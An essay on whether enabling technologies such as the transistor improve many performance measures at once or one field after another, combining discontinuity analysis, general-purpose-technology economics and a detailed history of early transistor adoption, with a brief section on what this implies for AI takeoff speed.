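# How enabling technologies such as the transistor and the laser spread across many measures of performance

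## What it means for an invention to spread across many measures

The transistor is a small solid device that amplifies electrical signals or switches them on and off. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, two physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, got the first one working on 16 December 1947. It amplified a signal up to 100 times, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. When they demonstrated it to senior colleagues a week later, the sound came through at once, while vacuum tubes needed time to warm up, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Hearing aids, radios, telephone exchanges and computers all came to depend on transistors, and each is judged by different measures, such as weight, battery life, calls handled or calculations per second. Did those measures jump together after 1947, or did one product after another improve over decades?

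The early dates look more like a sequence. Bell Labs announced the device in June 1948, and *The New York Times* put the story on its radio page, according to Laws (2022) in *The Surface State Job*. Regular manufacture began in 1951. The first American consumer product to contain a transistor was a hearing aid, which went on sale in 1952 for $229.50. By 1954, 97% of hearing aids used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. Computers took longer. A team at Manchester University showed a prototype transistor computer in November 1953, but new designs did not use transistors throughout until 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. Transistors cost more than tubes at first, so they sold first to buyers who would pay extra for small size and low power use.

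Two products are a small sample, and their figures are not fully comparable. The hearing-aid figure describes what manufacturers had already switched to, while the computer date describes what engineers were putting into new designs. Measuring how fast an invention spread requires first deciding which event to count, and on which measure.

### Inventions, trends and jumps

An enabling technology, such as the transistor, the laser or the electric motor, is an invention whose main value lies in the other products and processes it improves or makes possible. *Three Faces of Technology's Value Creation* (Kapoor and Teece, 2021) describes the enabling side of a technology as its commercial use across several fields over time, which suggests that it reaches those fields in sequence. Some lasers suit only dermatology, while others serve dermatologists, factories and armies. *Profiting from Enabling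 Technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) points out that a laser fit for both industrial drilling and skin treatment tends to suit each job less well than a specialized one, so someone then has to fine-tune it for each field.

Economists use a stricter term, general-purpose technology, for an enabling technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Jovanovic and Rousseau take these criteria from a 1995 paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg and use them to compare electricity with information technology. The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management's *Enabling Technologies* treats the two terms as near-synonyms, but Gambardella and colleagues consider enabling technologies more limited, useful in several fields but not necessarily affecting the growth of the whole economy. The distinction is useful because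 an invention can improve a dozen measures of performance without visibly affecting national income.

A performance trend is the record over time of one such measure: calculations per dollar, say, or the longest bridge span. A discontinuity is a sudden advance on a performance trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the previous rate, that arrived early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study of historical jumps, gives a worked case. A measure has been gaining 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new device takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In symbols:

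D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

Here y₀ and y₁ are the old and new values, t₀ and t₁ are their dates, and r is the previous yearly gain. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

A trend can also change its growth rate, which means a lasting shift to faster or slower progress, with or without a discontinuity. The land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year when the first jet-propelled cars appeared, and soon afterwards it was rising by 164. Yet when AI Impacts compared the whole series with straight-line progress, no single record was more than ten years early, because the new records followed one another so closely. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, showed both a discontinuity and a change in growth rate. A compound that researchers found in 1987 put the highest known working temperature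 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

### Four events with four dates

An invention arrives in stages. First, a device works. Then a device of that kind sets a record on some measure that people already cared about. Next, a large share of the people or firms who could use the technology adopt it. Later still, it may affect productivity, the output an industry gets from an hour of work. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how fast an invention was, because they are citing different stages.

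Powered flight shows how far apart the first two can be. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but aircraft had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew it non-stop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the jump to a threshold in range. Early aircraft could fly only hundreds of feet. With enough range, the Wright Flyer, whose top speed was about 30 miles per hour, would have beaten the trend for ships by only about six years. Instead, aircraft speed improved year by year without affecting the Atlantic record, and when range reached some 1,600 miles, the record reflected sixteen years of gains all at once.

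The first devices of a new kind usually perform poorly. Grace's colleague Rick Korzekwa collected examples, including the first laser, whose spot was too dim to photograph for publication, and the first steamship to cross the Atlantic, which was slower than a fast sailing ship. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) suggests that the easiest way to make something work at all is to ignore most of what would make it useful. His clearest exception is the atomic bomb, because wartime secrecy and scarce materials forced its designers to solve the practical problems before the first test. He puts the chance that at least one of his proposed patterns is mostly wrong at about half.

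Adoption does not automatically follow a record either. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 probably raised the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day to a level 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, although the data are poor. Growers seem to have kept using other methods for at least sixty years. Productivity gains tend to come later still, because a field often also has to invest in equipment, skills, redesign and further invention before it benefits from an enabling technology.

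Other writers divide the process differently. Kapoor and Teece use the economist Joseph Schumpeter's distinction between invention, the new knowledge, and innovation, its commercial use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds diffusion as a third stage. His slides for *AI as Normal Technology* place large language models under invention and an AI code editor under innovation. In a legal example in Jotwell, a new model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. These schemes classify kinds of activity and have no separate category for the first record, which is what makes a chart look dramatic.

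Suppose a chemist builds a new kind of battery in year 0. It fails after ten charges and doesn't change any performance trend. In year 5 a team fits an improved version into an electric aircraft, which flies for 162 minutes. The previous year's endurance record was 100 minutes, and the record had been rising by 2 minutes a year. The flight therefore makes 31 years of progress at the previous rate in one year, a discontinuity of 30 years. The battery still costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, so warehouse owners ignore it. By year 12 it powers 5% of new forklifts, and by year 20 half of them. Warehouse output per hour starts to rise faster in year 25, once firms have rebuilt their depots without charging bays. An aviation reporter could correctly call the battery a sudden breakthrough, even though an economist studying warehouses could correctly call it slow.

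### Three patterns and a test

The evidence across many fields could show three patterns. In a synchronized jump, one cause produces discontinuities in several separate performance trends within a few years of each other. If the transistor had worked this way, hearing aids, radios, telephone exchanges and computers would all have departed from their old trend lines around the same time in the early 1950s. In a staggered spread, improvement reaches fields one after another, years or decades apart, though it may still be abrupt in every field.

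There may also be no jump at all. A shared driver is a steadily improving input, such as cheaper computing, that moves many trends in the same direction. The trends then rise together, but there is no particular year in which they all turn. Someone looking only at their correlation might mistake this for a synchronized jump. Korzekwa notes that progress in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth even when the underlying technology changed. The patterns can also mix. If each use of computing becomes worthwhile only below a certain price, a smooth fall in price will produce a string of separate starts, much as a smooth gain in the range of aircraft produced a jump in transatlantic travel.

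A simple test separates the patterns reasonably well:

1. List the performance trends that the invention affected, preferably before looking at any dates.
2. Date the bend in each trend, meaning the first year in which it clearly leaves the path that its earlier record would predict, whether through a discontinuity or a change of growth rate.
3. Measure the spread of the dates. The gap between the earliest and the latest will do for a short list; for a long one, the span that holds the middle half of the dates is less sensitive to a single odd field.

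If the battery bent the trend for aircraft in year 5, telephones in year 8, forklifts in year 14 and ships in year 30, the first and last bends are 25 years apart and the spread is staggered. A gap of two or three years would suggest a synchronized jump, if the same invention caused every bend. If most of the trends have no bend and simply follow the same falling cost, a shared driver is the better description.

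The test can easily mislead. Alcock and Brown's flight set records for carrying both passengers and a military payload across the Atlantic, so two trends jumped in the same year, but both jumps came from the same aircraft crossing the same ocean. As Grace remarks, anyone can define as many similar trends as they like, so the list should consist of measures from fields that had to do their own work to use the invention. The dates must also refer to the same kind of event. If one date marks a record and another marks wide adoption, two fields will appear to have advanced at different times even if they advanced together.

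Dating a bend also takes judgement. The land speed record has no discontinuity above ten years if the analyst fits one line to the whole series, but four if the analyst splits the series and fits several lines. Some data are also too sparse to date a bend closely. AI Impacts' figures for European book production are fifty or a hundred years apart, too far to distinguish a five-year spread from a thirty-year one.

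The spread is harder to judge for young technologies. Only the trends in the quick fields have bent so far, so the dates are closer together than they will be once trends in the slow fields bend too. For any invention less than a few decades old, a narrow spread is weak evidence of a synchronized jump unless the list also includes the trends that have not bent yet.

### Why the answer matters for AI takeoff

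AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes the speed of takeoff from its continuity, meaning whether abilities improve smoothly or in jumps. People who expect a gradual takeoff cite the history of other inventions. As Scott Alexander describes it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson's position is that each technology gives inventors a starting point for the next, from gears to the steam engine to the railway, over decades or centuries. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson argues that very lumpy advances are "quite rare", as are technologies that broadly improve abilities, so a technology with both properties must be rarer still. If past enabling technologies reached their fields one at a time, a reasonable first guess is that AI will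 too, which would give people in the later fields some warning.

One argument for an abrupt takeoff is that every field uses intelligence, including invention itself, so a single advance in AI could improve many measures at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. On this view, the transistor is a poor guide to how AI would spread, because people had to redesign computers to use transistors, while AI could do that kind of work itself.

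AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a related argument, that intelligence may come down to one simple algorithm. It responds that people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities have still been rare, but it leaves the question open. It also allows that AI that improves AI could accelerate progress so much that the result would look like a jump, even though no single step was one. Such a loop could begin in AI research alone, with other fields following later, so an abrupt takeoff does not strictly require a simultaneous jump across fields.

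Much of the disagreement is therefore about what delayed the later fields. If the delay came mostly from a shortage of people to do the redesign and further invention, capable AI could supply the labour and shorten the gaps between fields. If it came from waiting for old machines to wear out, trials to finish and customers to change their habits, more intelligence would help much less.

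## Why theory predicts an uneven spread

Economists have a standard explanation for why some fields take longer than others to benefit from the same invention. An enabling technology is of little use to a field until people there have done their own research on how to use it, and how much of that research is worth doing depends on how good the technology has become. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) turned this idea into a model. The working paper, published as a journal article in 1995, is the starting point for most later theory about general-purpose technologies.

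### One supplier and many users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one upstream industry, which makes the general-purpose technology, and many application sectors, which buy it as an input. In their main example, semiconductors, chip makers are upstream, and the makers of hearing aids, personal computers, medical scanners and cars are application sectors. These sectors may have nothing in common except that they buy chips.

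Both sides do research. Let z stand for the quality of the technology, such as the speed of a microprocessor, and w for its price. Let T stand for the technical level of one application sector, such as the effective speed of a finished computer. The sector chooses T to make its net payoff, V, as large as possible:

V = π(w, z, T) − C(T)

Here π is what the sector earns before paying for research, and C(T) is the cost of the research it needs to reach level T. Earnings rise when the technology gets better and fall when it gets dearer. The crucial assumption is about how z and T interact:

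∂²π / ∂z∂T > 0

The better the chip, the more a computer maker gains from another dollar of its own research. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this innovational complementarity. It leads each sector to choose a higher T when z rises.

The upstream firm faces a similar choice. It earns w − c on each unit, where c is the cost of making one, and it picks z to maximize

(w − c) × (units bought by all sectors) − (cost of reaching quality z)

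Sectors with more advanced products have more use for better chips, so a rise in any sector's technology level, T, gives the chip maker a reason to raise chip quality, z. A better microprocessor prompts better personal computers, whose makers then want a better microprocessor. The process settles when neither the chip maker nor any sector wants to change its own research, given what the others are doing. There are typically at least two such equilibria, one with low T and z and one with high, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg analyse the best one.

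### Too little, too late

Even at the best resting point, the supplier and its users achieve less than they could by planning their research together. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that joint planning would raise z, and T in every sector, without causing any sector to drop out. The proof assumes that users as a group gain more from an improvement in quality than the supplier does, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider more plausible than the reverse.

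An invented example illustrates the source of the shortfall. A supplier at level z and a user at level T together create a value of z + T + zT/2, and each pays research costs equal to half the square of its own level. A single firm would set both levels at 2. If the two are separate firms and each keeps half the value, the supplier chooses a z of only 1 when T is 2. The user responds by cutting T to 0.75, the supplier then cuts z to about 0.69, and both eventually settle at about 0.67, a third of the level a single firm would choose. Without the zT/2 term, which represents the complementarity, they would reach half the single-firm level. Complementarity deepens the shortfall because each side invests less when the other does, through the same feedback that speeds up progress when both invest more.

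No single price gives both the supplier and its users the right incentive to do research. If the supplier sells chips at cost, users have the right incentive, but the supplier earns nothing from its own research. If it could charge every user exactly what the chips were worth to them, the supplier would have the right incentive, but users would have none. Stronger patent protection for chip makers also changes what users get from their research, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg warn against judging it in isolation.

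A further problem is that users have no reason to consider how their demand benefits other users. When personal computer makers demand better chips, for example, car makers get better chips too. A large early buyer can partly make up for this. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Defense Department wanted components well beyond what existing technology could deliver, and it was willing to carry some of the risk. Its purchases may have started the feedback, although private buyers such as IBM and the Bell System also contributed. Even with such purchases, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe a process that takes decades.

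The "too late" part of the argument comes from a second version of the model, in which the supplier and users take turns. The supplier brings out a new generation, users develop products for it, and the supplier then develops the next one. When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were writing, computer makers knew that Intel's next microprocessor, the 586, was due in late 1992 with at least twice the performance of the 486. They could do some of their design work in advance, but the rest had to wait until they had a 586 to test. Each round takes longer when more of the work has to wait, and each side invests less in a round when it can foresee less of the other's plans.

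None of this yet produces a staggered spread. In the turn-taking version, all application sectors move at the same moment because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg deliberately left out how the technology passes from one to another. Many later growth models treat all sectors as identical, which Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, describe as analytically convenient rather than empirically accurate. A model in which a new technology lifts every sector together is therefore poor evidence for a synchronized jump, because the symmetry is an assumption of the model.

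### Which fields go first

The simpler version of the model implies an order of adoption, although Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention it only in passing. A sector uses the technology only if V is at least zero, meaning its gains at least cover the cost of its own research. As quality rises and price falls, more sectors pass that point, and the sector with the smallest V adopts last. A field tends to adopt early if even a crude and expensive version is valuable there, or if using it takes little extra research. Hearing aids fit this description well, since their buyers accepted the high price of early transistors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg list the order for semiconductors as hearing aids, then radios, then television sets and computers, with a burst of new uses once the microprocessor arrived.

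In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) modeled how a new technology spreads through sectors that differ from one another and adopt it in sequence. Each adoption starts a two-phase cycle. In models of this family, the economy typically slows while people develop what they need to use the new technology, then speeds up. Once every sector has adopted, they all resume research in what Helpman and Trajtenberg call a "second wave", and sustained growth follows. In this model, then, all sectors advance together only at the end of the sequence, whereas in a synchronized jump they would do so from the start.

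The order in which sectors adopt a technology may affect more than those sectors. Helpman and Trajtenberg used numerical simulations to study how the order affects welfare, and they used the transistor to work out which features make a sector an early adopter or a laggard. If early adopters are also heavy buyers, their spending should help other sectors adopt the technology sooner.

The order in which fields adopt a technology is likely to be messier than a ranking by payoff. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey object in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that the early models, including Helpman and Trajtenberg's, assume everyone recognizes a general-purpose technology when it arrives and can foresee its value over its whole life. In practice, it often takes a long time to tell whether an invention will have wide uses. A field with much to gain could easily adopt the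 technology late because nobody in it has seen the use.

The high-pressure steam engine, for example, spread through mining, factories and ships on very different timetables, according to Nuvolari in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*. Engineers in each field worked out their own design rules, largely by trial and error, and improvements that succeeded in one field sometimes failed in another. In manufacturing, engineers' resistance to the idea of high pressure delayed adoption more than technical difficulty did. Nuvolari doubts that this was a single technology diffusing across sectors.

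A field may also have to wait for a different design. The IBM mainframe became the standard computer for administration in large organizations, but Bresnahan and Yin recount that it did not suit everyone who could have used a computer. A faster mainframe would not have helped the people it didn't suit much. Minicomputers and workstations came to serve some of them, and eventually became good enough to compete for IBM's original customers.

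### A calculation with thresholds

How far apart the fields end up depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose a component gets 30% better each year on some measure, such as performance per dollar. Three uses become practical only when it is 10, 100 and 1,000 times better than it is today. If F is the improvement a use needs and g is the yearly rate, the wait in years is

t = ln F / ln(1 + g)

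The tenfold use takes 2.303 divided by 0.262, or about 9 years, and the other two take about 18 and 26 years. The component improves smoothly throughout, but each use starts abruptly, as transatlantic flight and later transatlantic missiles did.

If the component instead improves tenfold every year, the same three uses become practical after 1, 2 and 3 years.

| Yearly improvement | 10-fold use | 100-fold use | 1,000-fold use | Gap from first to last |
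|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 26.3 years | 17.6 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 900% (tenfold) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years |

The rows differ only in how long the uses take to arrive. In every row the order is the same, and the last use takes three times as long as the first. With thresholds this far apart, the component would have to improve about 4.6-fold a year for all three uses to arrive within three years of each other.

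Uses can also arrive close together because their thresholds are similar, even if improvement is slower. At 30% a year, uses that needed 10-fold, 12-fold and 15-fold improvements would arrive within about a year and a half of one another. So theory predicts a staggered spread only when thresholds are far apart relative to the rate of improvement, and it doesn't predict whether they usually are. The theory is also hard to test on past inventions. People seldom wrote down in advance how good a component would have to be, and a historian who infers the thresholds from the dates of adoption can make the theory fit almost any sequence.

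The calculation so far assumes that a field can use the component as soon as it is good enough. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model suggests that each sector must also do research of its own. Sectors may need other complementary investment too, such as the rearranged factories that electric motors required. Suppose the three fields need 2, 5 and 15 years of such work after they reach their thresholds. If the component improves by 30% a year, they are ready after roughly 11, 23 and 41 years. If it improves tenfold a year, they are ready after 3, 7 and 18 years. The gap between the first field and the last shrinks from about 31 years to 15. Without the extra work, it shrank from about 18 years to 2. When a component improves very quickly, almost all of the remaining gap comes from differences in how long the fields' own work takes.

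Users who see an improvement coming can do some of their work beforehand, as computer makers did for the 586, but they can't prepare this way for an advance that nobody expected. The rate of improvement is also unlikely to stay constant. Each sector that adopts the technology gives the supplier more reason to do research, so later gaps could be shorter than a constant rate implies. AI that helped to improve AI could raise its own rate of improvement further.

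### Is "general-purpose technology" a useful category?

Much of this theory concerns technologies that economists have already labelled general-purpose, and some historians doubt that the label refers to anything definite. Petralia (2018) contrasts the precision of the theoretical models with a lack of convincing evidence. The economic historian Alexander Field, a prominent critic, gives the cotton gin and the felt-tipped pen as counterexamples (quoted by Bekar and colleagues from a 2011 book). The cotton gin had one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but was only a slight improvement on what people already had. Field also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to support general lessons.

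The list of general-purpose technologies has grown. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and chemical engineering alongside steam engines and semiconductors. David and Wright had already worried in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that "the concept may be getting out of hand". Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations* by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, asked why ships and printing presses qualified when the pulley, the ball-bearing and the screw, which is part of almost any mechanical device, did not.

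Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey have since replied in detail. They propose six characteristics that a technology must have:

- it develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies;
- it makes many later inventions possible;
- some of those inventions transform economic, social or political life;
- it has no close substitutes;
- it has a wide array of applications;
- it starts crude and becomes more complex.

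They exclude the felt-tipped pen because other pens can do its job, and they say similar reasoning excludes the screw. On borderline cases, they point out that economists sort industries into monopolies, oligopolies and competitive markets, although the number of firms varies continuously. They want a long list because they are interested in how several such technologies interact, as biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics now do.

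This is a reasonable defence of the category as a tool for theory, but the criteria are still open to dispute. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the rule about close substitutes because electricity, which everyone accepts as a general-purpose technology, competed hard with gas for the household market in the 1930s. Without that rule, there has to be another reason to exclude the pen. Bekar and colleagues also hold that evidence can show that a technology is general-purpose but can rarely show that it is not, since researchers may have missed some of its uses. The label is less informative because it can so rarely be refuted.

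Researchers also disagree about whether a general-purpose technology must visibly affect the whole economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau build a "protracted aggregate impact" into their definition. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use in manufacturing in five countries and found no general boost to productivity, which they took as a reason to doubt the theory. Bekar and colleagues answer that only some of the models predict such a boost. They count the laser as a general-purpose technology, although it fitted easily into existing ways of working and so didn't greatly disrupt the economy. In simulations of a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey, several general-purpose technologies overlap, and their effects on national output usually cancel out. But that model assumes slow diffusion, so it isn't independent evidence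 that diffusion is slow.

A laser has to reach a certain power or price before a given trade can use it, whether or not economists call it a general-purpose technology. Hindsight is a more serious problem for studying timing than the choice of label. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no definite moment when it became one. They also mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the right characteristics but which nobody had made efficient enough to spread widely. Lists of general-purpose technologies leave out such failures and favour inventions for which people have had several decades to find new uses. Anyone who estimates the usual pace of spread from such a list will probably find long, staggered histories partly because of how the list was made.

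## The transistor, from laboratory device to computers

Theory predicts that an improving component will be used for easy tasks before demanding ones. The transistor is a good test of this because engineers and trade papers recorded what it could and couldn't do while it was still spreading.

A transistor lets a small electrical signal control a larger current. If the larger current follows every rise and fall of the signal, the transistor amplifies the signal. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) gives the example of a hearing aid, which turns a faint current from a microphone into a stronger one for a tiny loudspeaker. If the signal only turns the larger current on or off, the transistor is a switch, and computers use switches to represent 1s and 0s.

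Vacuum tubes had done both jobs for decades. Inside an airless glass bulb, a hot filament gives off electrons, and the voltage on a wire grid controls how many of them reach a metal plate. The filament draws power constantly, gives off heat and eventually burns out. This was a nuisance in a radio with one or two tubes, but a serious problem in machines that used large numbers of them. ENIAC, an early electronic computer completed in 1946, had 17,468 tubes, weighed 30 tons and drew 174 kilowatts, according to Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor*.

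### The first devices

The 1947 transistor had two metal points pressed very close together on a piece of germanium, and no filament. Germanium is a semiconductor, which conducts electricity better than glass but worse than a metal. A small positive voltage at one point made the germanium beneath the other conduct better, so more current flowed there, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* explains.

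This point-contact transistor added hiss to the signal and was easy to overload or contaminate. At first only about 20% of those produced worked. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, reports that workers had to build every one by hand and that slamming a door could change how a transistor behaved. Transistors also behaved differently from tubes, so engineers couldn't simply put them into existing circuits. By 1952 Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, and a few other firms had made about 90,000 of them, mostly for the military, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*. Mail-order catalogues listed them at $18 each that summer. At that price, according to Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production* (1952), a transistor was practical only where extreme miniaturization or some other special need ruled out a tube.

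William Shockley, who led the Bell Labs group, had worked out a better design by the end of January 1948. His junction transistor has three layers of crystal, and a small current into the thin middle layer controls a larger one through all three. His team grew a suitable crystal in April 1950, and Bell announced the device in 1951. It behaved much more predictably, but making it wasted germanium and wiring it was awkward. In *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*, Ross, a former president of Bell Labs, says the first readily manufactured transistor was a third design, the alloy transistor, which John Saby of General Electric announced in 1952. Ross estimates that after the scientific work ended, the industry took about eight years to turn the invention into a sound product.

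### Why hearing aids came first

A hearing aid needed only about three amplifying devices, and it handled low-frequency sounds, so slow transistors were good enough. Tubes ran down expensive batteries, which gave users a strong reason to pay for transistors. A transistor cost about five times as much as a comparable tube, but *Sic Transit Transistor* cites an estimate that users saved enough on batteries to recover the difference within a year.

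The first hearing aid with a transistor, from Sonotone in December 1952, still had two tubes beside its one transistor and was no smaller than earlier aids. Running costs therefore fell first, and the aids shrank once manufacturers had redesigned their circuits and found other parts that were small enough. The Computer History Museum dates an all-transistor aid from Maico to 1953. Three-quarters of the hearing aids made that year contained transistors, and annual sales rose from 225,000 to 335,000 after years of slow growth. Bell's licensing terms may also have helped. It licensed its transistor patents to other firms from 1952, and it waived the royalties on hearing aids in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

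### Radios, cars and television

Portable radios involved a similar trade-off, but they needed faster transistors. Frank Dukat, a product manager at the electronics firm Raytheon, set out the requirements in *The Transistor in Industry* in May 1956. As a rule of thumb, he reckoned that a transistor could match a tube's performance only up to about a fifth of the transistor's cut-off frequency, where its amplification has clearly begun to fall. Most of the amplification in a radio took place at 0.455 megahertz, which required a cut-off of 2 to 2.5 megahertz. The stage that handled the incoming broadcast needed a cut-off of about 8 megahertz. Alloy transistors could approach 10 megahertz, so they were just fast enough for radios.

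The Regency TR-1, the first transistor radio sold to American consumers, appeared in October 1954 at $49.95. It contained four transistors, and more than 100,000 people bought one. Haggerty of Texas Instruments, which supplied the transistors, wanted a mass market and decided not to wait for better devices, according to Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*. Within a few years competition had cut the price of the simplest transistor radios to about $25, although labour still made up about 35% of one transistor maker's costs, according to U.S. Radio.

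The output stage of a car radio had to deliver about 3 watts to the loudspeaker, and early power transistors amplified too weakly at the currents this required. Engineers solved the problem by adding a little gallium to the indium in one part of the transistor. Even then, drivers had no reason to pay extra for a smaller radio that used less power, so manufacturers put a transistor in the output stage and kept tubes in the rest. These hybrid sets were just arriving when Dukat wrote.

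Several limitations kept transistors out of television sets. By Dukat's rule, amplifying a 200-megahertz broadcast would require a transistor with a cut-off frequency of 1,000 megahertz. The picture tube in a 21-inch set needed a signal that swung by more than 100 volts, while the faster transistors on sale typically failed at around 10 volts. Most of a set's power went into steering the electron beam across the screen, which no transistor could yet do. Dukat expected transistors to appear in television sets once they cost as little as tubes.

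### Military buyers

Soldiers carried heavier batteries than hearing-aid users did, and their equipment had to work in extreme heat and cold. The US Army Signal Corps began making transistors on a very small scale in 1949. By 1953 the armed services were paying for half of Bell's transistor research, and the Defense Department was funding trial production lines at five companies, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011).

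Heat was the main obstacle. Dukat put the practical limit for most germanium circuits at 150°F, or about 65°C. Silicon transistors, which Texas Instruments introduced in 1954, worked at up to 150°C, but silicon was harder to process because it melts at a much higher temperature than germanium and reacts with the crucible. A silicon transistor cost $23.95 that year, compared with $3.56 for a germanium one. The armed services paid the difference and quickly put silicon transistors into radar and missiles. In early 1958 IBM bought 100 silicon transistors at $150 each from a new company, Fairchild Semiconductor, for the B-70 bomber's onboard computer. No established manufacturer could meet the specification, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958*.

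Military demand grew along with the civilian market. The federal government bought 38% of American semiconductor shipments by value in 1955 and 48% in 1960. These purchases probably helped civilian buyers too, because they added to total output, and Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of total output cut production costs by 20 to 30%.

### Why computers waited

A computer needs thousands of fast switches that behave alike, and it may give wrong answers if even one fails. Suppose that one transistor in a hundred fails each year. On average, a hearing aid with three transistors would fail about once every 33 years, while a computer with 10,000 would fail every three or four days.

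Transistors became far more reliable than that. Ross reports that manufacturers eventually reduced failures in germanium transistors to less than one per hundred million hours of use. At that rate, the same computer would run for more than a year between failures. But progress was slow. Transistors turned out to be sensitive to humidity, which embarrassed an industry that had advertised them as having nothing that could fail. Manufacturers sealed them in metal and glass as a stopgap, and Ross says a complete solution took almost 20 years.

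Speed was the other obstacle. The frequency a transistor can handle depends on how quickly charge crosses its middle layer, so a faster transistor needs a thinner layer. Alloy transistors had middle layers about 10 micrometres thick. In 1954 Charles Lee made a transistor with a layer about 1 micrometre thick by letting impurities seep into the crystal from its surface, and it had a cut-off frequency of 500 megahertz. Silicon transistors coped better with heat, but according to the Computer History Museum's *1961*, none was faster than germanium transistors until July 1961, and early ones were too slow for many computers.

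Engineers built transistor computers more than five years before businesses could buy one. The Manchester team showed its prototype in November 1953, and Bell Labs finished TRADIC for the US Air Force in January 1954. Burroughs delivered a guidance computer for the Atlas missile in 1955, and it went into operation in 1957. The first transistor computer that businesses could buy, General Electric's 210, arrived in June 1959. According to *Sic Transit Transistor*, transistors cut power use by 95% in IBM's first transistorized machine, which also did without air conditioning.

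Some manufacturers were slow to adopt the transistor because they had committed to a different component. Sperry Rand, a leading computer maker, preferred magnetic amplifiers, which control a current with coils of wire around iron or ferrite cores. In 1956, nine years after the transistor was invented, the company announced that such devices would make transistors obsolete. It had already won a contract to build LARC, a very fast computer for a government-funded laboratory in California, for an estimated $2.85 million. It had to redesign the machine with transistors and finished it in 1960, two years late, after spending $19 million.

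### Telephone exchanges and the integrated circuit

The telephone system, for which Bell had wanted the transistor, was among the slowest to benefit. Langlois recounts in *Computers and Semiconductors* that in the 1930s Mervin Kelly, then research director at Bell Labs, already thought electromechanical relays would be unable to handle the growing number of calls. An electronic exchange would connect calls faster, but one built with tubes would have needed huge banks of them, each running hot and likely to fail after some months of constant use. Bell put transistors into some telephone equipment early on, but the exchange needed them in great numbers and with very long lives. In 1956 Dukat still described a fully electronic switchboard as something that transistors had made feasible.

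A new manufacturing method, the planar process, eventually helped every field that needed many transistors. In late 1957 or early 1958, Jean Hoerni of Fairchild proposed leaving a layer of silicon dioxide on the finished transistor to protect its sensitive junctions from contamination. The planar process makes many flat transistors at once on a thin slice of silicon. It turned what had been partly a handcraft into high-volume automated production, according to the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?*.

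By then large computers had as many as 200,000 separate components, and connecting them was becoming the bottleneck. The integrated circuit puts the transistors and their connections on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments assembled one by hand in 1958, and in 1959 Fairchild's Robert Noyce showed how to make them with the planar process. Commercial sales began in 1961. The US government bought the entire output in 1962, and commercial customers followed as prices fell, repeating the earlier pattern. Integrated circuits drove progress in many fields after 1965.

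### When transistors overtook tubes

The American sales figures are good for some years but missing for others. Those for 1954 and 1955 come from an industry association, as cited by Dukat. The 1958 figure, which is for production, comes from the CIA's *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR* (1959). The next two rows come from Weekly Television Digest (1960), and the last comes from Invention & Technology. The average price is sales divided by units.

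| Period | Transistors (millions) | Factory sales ($ millions) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1.3 | 5.1 | $3.89 |
| 1955 | 3.6 | 12.3 | $3.36 |
| 1958 | 47 | – | – |
| 1959 | 82.3 | 222.0 | $2.70 |
| January–September 1960 | 90.3 | 222.2 | $2.46 |
| 1966 | about 850 | – | – |

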